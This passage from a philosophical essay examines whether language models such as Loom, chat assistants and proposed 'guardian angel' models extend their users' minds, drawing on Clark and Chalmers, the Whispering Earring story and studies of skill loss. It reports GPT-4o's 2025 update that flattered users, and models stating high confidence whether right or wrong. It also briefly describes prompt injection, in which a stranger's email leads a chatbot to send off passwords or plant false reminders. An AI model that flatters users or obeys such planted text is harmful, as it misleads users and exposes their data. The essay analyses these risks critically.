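Loom fails three of the four conditions, but they are conditions for belief, and nobody uses Loom mainly as a memory. The Tetris argument suits it better. A Tetris player turns a shape to see whether it fits, and a Loom user generates eight continuations to see where an idea might go. Both act on the screen in order to think. Clark and Chalmers likewise count it as part of thought when a Scrabble player rearranges tiles to find words. It would be strange to require automatic trust here, since people reject many of the ideas that occur to them, and those ideas are still theirs. So the objection from Margondai and colleagues is much stronger against a model that serves as memory than against one that serves as imagination. But a Scrabble player has to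 find the words, whereas in Loom the model writes nearly all of them. Rupert could also say that Loom only prompts thinking that takes place in the user's head.

### Claims the user never accepted

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with a language model. He asks where the museum is, the model correctly answers 53rd Street, and he goes there. "The Extended Mind" (1998) implies that he believed the museum was there before he asked. But the model would also have told him the length of a river he has never heard of, so by the same reasoning he believed that too, along with countless other things. Philosophers call this problem "cognitive bloat". Some of the model's answers would also be false. On other questions, there would be no fact about what Otto believed, because the model may give one figure today and another tomorrow.

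The condition of past endorsement prevents this. Otto accepted the museum's address when he wrote it down, but he has never considered the river. Dropping the condition would change little for a notebook, since the owner's entries meet it anyway, but it would count almost everything a language model can say as part of its user's mind.

Past endorsement also makes automatic trust reasonable. Otto can skip the check when he reads an entry because he made it when he wrote the entry. He may still be wrong, as his twin was about 51st Street, but the error is his own. When a model produces a new claim, nobody has already checked it for the user. Trusting the claim automatically therefore risks taking on an error, but a user who examines it first no longer meets the condition of automatic trust. The model's tone is little help in deciding which claims to examine. Margondai and colleagues cite a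 2024 finding that language models' stated confidence was 80 to 100% whether or not they were right.

A user can get around this problem by checking a claim once, saving it, and relying on the saved copy after that. The saved copies work like Otto's notebook but are easier to search. Clark and Chalmers expected something similar when they wrote that certain files on a computer might qualify even if the Internet did not. Ruby's Exobrain could qualify too, as long as it returns what Ruby said. But if a model summarises a note or merges it with others, it may return a sentence that Ruby never accepted.

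Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues that human memory reconstructs the past and regulates what a person accepts as true. Otto's notebook does neither, so Popple concludes that it doesn't do the same job as Inga's memory and that the extended-mind thesis fails. A language model is a little more like memory than the notebook is, since it composes each answer afresh. But Inga's memory reconstructs her own past, while a model draws mostly on what other people have written.

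### Part of the mind, or an exocortex

Popple's complaint is close to Houston's reason for not counting writing as an exocortex. But Popple concludes that the notebook is not part of Otto's mind, which Houston's definition does not settle. The notebook may well be part of his mind, but it is not an exocortex in Houston's sense because it regulates nothing. If Otto forgets that he was going to the museum, the notebook does not remind him.

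Taking something away from a person is more serious if it is part of their mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as grave as interfering with the person. If an assistant's notes are part of its user's memory, a company that deletes them removes part of that memory. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

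A device could also regulate thought without being part of the mind. A teacher who notices a pupil's attention drifting and points back to the problem regulates the pupil's thinking but remains a separate person. A headset might do the same for an adult. If the wearer treated each prompt as advice and sometimes refused it, the headset would not meet the condition of automatic trust, but it could still direct much of the wearer's attention. Rupert could deny that any machine has ever been part of a person's mind and still accept that someone might one day build Houston's regulator.

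## Does the user stay in charge?

*Cyborgism* claims that the human is "the only one steering" because the base model has no goals. Such a model never makes a worse prediction to push a text in a particular direction. An agent does have preferences, which nudge its thinking at critical points, and its user usually can't see them.

Elsewhere in the post, Kees and janus are less sure, and warn that people may build systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody has stated the relevant intuitions about agency precisely. One commenter considered this the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg, because nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of.

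### Who steers a Loom session

Another commenter thought that cyborgism could strengthen human agency, but that the unqualified claim about steering was false because the model steers too. Its continuations reflect patterns it learned from its training text. A third reader gave the example of a model writing that men are doctors and women are nurses when nothing in the text calls for it.

Suppose the turn that a user would most like a text to take appears in a share q of the model's continuations. The chance that at least one of eight continuations offers it is

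1 − (1 − q)⁸.

If an idea appears in 10% of the model's continuations, a user who reads eight of them has a 57% chance of seeing it. If it appears in 1%, the chance is about 8%, and the user would have to read a hundred continuations on average to come across it once. A user who already has the idea can type it in, as janus often did with half a sentence, but one who hasn't thought of it won't notice that it is missing. The model's tendencies also remain in anything the user isn't watching for. If nine in ten continuations make the doctor a man, and the user chooses only for the plot, about nine in ten of the doctors will be men. So the model can affect the direction of the text even when only the user has goals.

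The user and the model might also end up with a goal that neither had. One commenter expected a failed cyborg to look more like "an emergent goal structure that wasn't really present in either part" than like a struggle for power. The commenter gave no example, but a user might pick a bleak continuation because it is the most vivid, and the model might continue in the same vein because the text is now bleak. After fifty rounds, the story could be one of despair, which the user never set out to write.

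One user who had experienced something like this wrote that after long sessions "your thoughts and generated text have no barrier", much as a player stops noticing the game controller. The user warned that people in this state lose sleep, that the characters' remarks can hurt them, and that a model will keep extending a negative line of thought unless somebody redirects it. Another reader had enjoyed mixing their thoughts with the generated text and had felt most like themselves while doing it.

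Janus knew the feeling and designed interfaces to encourage it, believing that a good interface should be invisible. But janus also found that seeing many branches at once partly broke the illusion, because each statement was plainly one of countless things the model might have produced. GPT's remarks therefore upset janus less than the same remarks from a person would have, although those that felt true still had an effect. This eases the worry about getting hurt more than the worry about control. A user who sees eight branches can tell that none of them was inevitable, but can't tell from them what the model hardly ever writes. Users are also most likely to adopt the remarks that feel true.

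### The Whispering Earring

A model's influence might be harmful even if it always served the user. In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) published a short story, known as "The Whispering Earring", about a device that always serves its wearer. The earring gives advice that begins "Better for you if you...". It first advises every wearer to take it off, and if the wearer refuses, it never repeats the suggestion. Its later advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have decided alone, and it is meant to make the wearer happy, not to further a goal of the earring's own.

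At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it advises on bedtimes and breakfasts, and finally it directs single muscle movements through hisses and clicks that the wearer learns to obey by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, and the histories of 274 of them record no one regretting the advice. But the priests preparing the bodies for burial notice that the neocortex has wasted away, while the parts of the brain that handle reflexes have grown. A visiting sage talks with the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest part of the treasure vaults.

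Most readers take the story as a warning against handing over one's decisions, even to something wise and kind. When a commenter wrote that it hardly mattered who was living such a good life, Alexander asked whether people would swallow a worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived a similar but better life. According to a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, however, he wrote in a later post that the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", and not about technology that isn't truly part of the user. One participant objected that the story doesn't fit that moral because the earring has a mind of its own. That seems right, since the wearer's power grows only because the earring makes more of the decisions.

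*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* (2026) disputes the usual reading. The essay argues that since a wearer with no working neocortex still loves the same family and likes the same breakfast, the information behind this must be stored in the earring, the only place left. It concludes that the wearer may have moved into the earring instead of dying, like the characters in a Greg Egan story who replace their brains with a jewel that has learned to copy them. This relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whatever the mind runs on. The essay also treats the earring's first warning as a rough form of informed consent. The author, who takes stimulants for ADHD, compares the earring to a drug that helps people do what they already wanted to do.

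Readers of *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* on LessWrong replied that Egan's jewel makes the decisions its owner would have made, whereas the earring makes better ones. One of them wrote that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the chess program Stockfish, he would win more games but "he will play less chess". The author answered that Ritalin also leads to better decisions. But people who take Ritalin still make their own decisions, including what to have for breakfast. The author may be right that the earring's wearer survives in some form, but the wearer would still have stopped making the choices.

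A participant in the frontpage discussion argued that people form their values partly by trying things and regretting some of them, so a device that prevents all regret also prevents its wearer from finding out what to want. This answers a possible defence of the earring, that the goals remain the wearer's own and matter more than the work of achieving them. The argument doesn't depend on the withered brain, which Alexander simply wrote into the story, and it also applies to much weaker devices.

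The essay caused a small dispute about who had steered it. Its author disclosed using Claude to structure the drafts, and a commenter suggested that the model had gone along with a weak argument and padded it out. The author replied that the arguments predated the model's involvement, and that the model had mainly prompted an explanation of Parfit. Readers can't tell from the finished text who is right, because it would read the same either way.

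### Skill and judgment

The essay concedes that today's language models are not the earring, since they are neither perfectly competent nor reliably honest. No experiment has tested whether their users' brains wither, but several have tested whether people learn less or make worse judgments when they use a model for some of their thinking.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their textbook and notes, with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers. The chat version raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without any help, pupils who had used the chat version scored 17%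 lower than the textbook group, although they didn't think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the textbook group, despite their much higher practice scores. Since both versions used the same model, the harm came from the way pupils used it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who had the assistant write the code or fix each error for them generally scored below 40%, while those who used it to understand the code scored 65% or more. But only about two dozen people had the assistant, and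 they chose how to use it, so the high scorers may simply have been more curious. Bastani and colleagues offer better evidence that the style of use makes the difference, because they decided which pupils got which version.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave report three experiments in which a total of 1,372 participants tried to solve puzzles that had an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The news report *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) uses the same phrase for students who let a chatbot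 replace their thinking. Landymore also quotes the researcher Jan Kulveit, who argues that people could gradually lose influence without any AI trying to take it, because handing things over seems worthwhile in the short term.

None of these experiments tested expert users of Loom. Someone who reads eight continuations and rejects seven is constantly exercising judgment, much as Shen and Tamkin's best scorers did. But such a user writes very little, so the skill most at risk would be composing a paragraph from scratch, and nobody has measured that. The school and programming experiments also measured how well people learned something new, not whether experts lost a skill they already had.

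### A system that someone else owns

Alexander's earring serves only its wearer's interests, but a commercial language model belongs to a company. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen describes today's chatbots as "deeply misaligned with you, and aligned with their owners". The owners make money from subscriptions and advertising, and Branwen expects replacing workers to be much more profitable for them than helping workers.

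An owner can change the system while people are relying on it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas. The company reversed the update within days. People who asked ChatGPT about an important decision that week got more encouragement than they would have a month earlier, from what looked like the same system.

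A system's owner can also take it away. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would shut off code-davinci-002, one of the base models that janus used most. The chat model it recommended as a replacement was of little use to people who worked by branching. After protests, OpenAI kept the old model available to researchers who applied for access. A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT overnight. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

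Macx could at least download part of his metacortex from a backup after his glasses were stolen. A Loom user can keep the tree of text but not a model that runs only on a company's servers. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download their parameters. But Branwen estimates that these models have trailed the best proprietary ones by six to twelve months, and he doubts that most people will ever want to run their own servers.

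Outsiders can attack the system too. *Securing the Exocortex* (2014), by Tamara Bonaci and colleagues, is one of the few academic papers to use the word before language models. It defines an exocortex as a wearable or implanted computer that augments high-level thinking, and concentrates on brain-computer interfaces and a threat called "brain spyware". A malicious program shows the user pictures, such as several banks' logos, and records the brain's involuntary response to the familiar one, so the user reveals private information without typing or saying anything.

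Users type their plans and worries into a language model, so an attacker can learn them without reading anyone's brain. An attacker can also put instructions into an email or web page that the model will read. Branwen points out that a chatbot has trouble telling its user's words from anyone else's, so a stranger's email might get it to send off the user's passwords. If someone uses the model as a memory, a stranger could plant a false reminder in the same way. The user would be more likely to believe it because of the same kind of trust that made Otto's notebook part of his mind.

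### Guardian angels and co-regulation

Branwen's remedy is a personal model, or "guardian angel", for each user. It would start from a model whose output is as varied as possible and learn from everything its user had written. When unsure what the user would want, it would ask, then immediately train on the answer to avoid repeating the mistake. Branwen speculates that such a model would also resist planted instructions, because it would treat a stranger's email as text to read, not as a command. It would run on tamper-proof servers, with encryption to keep the host from handing over its data. Branwen suggests designing for a price of over $1,000 a month at first, and in summer 2026 was exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of personal writing and chat logs.

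This would resolve much of the conflict between user and owner, but not all. Branwen has founded a startup to build guardian angels, and its customers would have to trust that its hardware was secure and that the company would survive. A guardian angel also uncomfortably resembles the earring, which shared its wearer's goals too. Branwen wants it to ask many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones each day. One test of the prototype is whether it can turn a single sentence, such as "Why pay toilets are not a public good", into an essay that Branwen would publish unchanged. At half a bit per character, the rate Branwen allows for image prompts, that sentence's 37 characters supply fewer than 19 bits, about as many as six choices, each among eight equally likely continuations.

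Branwen could fairly answer that the user steered the model earlier, through years of writing from which it learned what they think. But this means the user's past self did the steering. Someone who changes their mind has to notice that the model still reflects their old view, and the better its essays are, the less reason they have to check. Branwen tries to guard against this with a rule that a guardian angel must help its user develop and not just settle for their present preferences, but the proposal includes no test of whether it does.

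Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that safety work should treat the person and the AI as one system whose parts regulate each other. An AI can affect which facts and options people notice before they start to deliberate, so checking only its final answer may be too late. They object only to unstructured delegation, and want systems that give their reasons and sources, admit uncertainty and prompt users to verify claims when the stakes are high. They would add some interruptions on purpose, though Branwen counts every interruption as a drawback.

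They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that turning its main ideas into measurements remains an open problem. One measurement they suggest is the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, that is, how many bits knowing one reveals about the other. But mutual information is symmetric:

I(person; AI) = I(AI; person).

The measure comes out the same whether the AI has learned to follow the person or the person has learned to follow the AI. A second proposed measure, how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, is more promising. Shaw and Nave's experiments show how to test the direction of influence by changing the AI's answer at random and seeing whether the person's answer changes with it.
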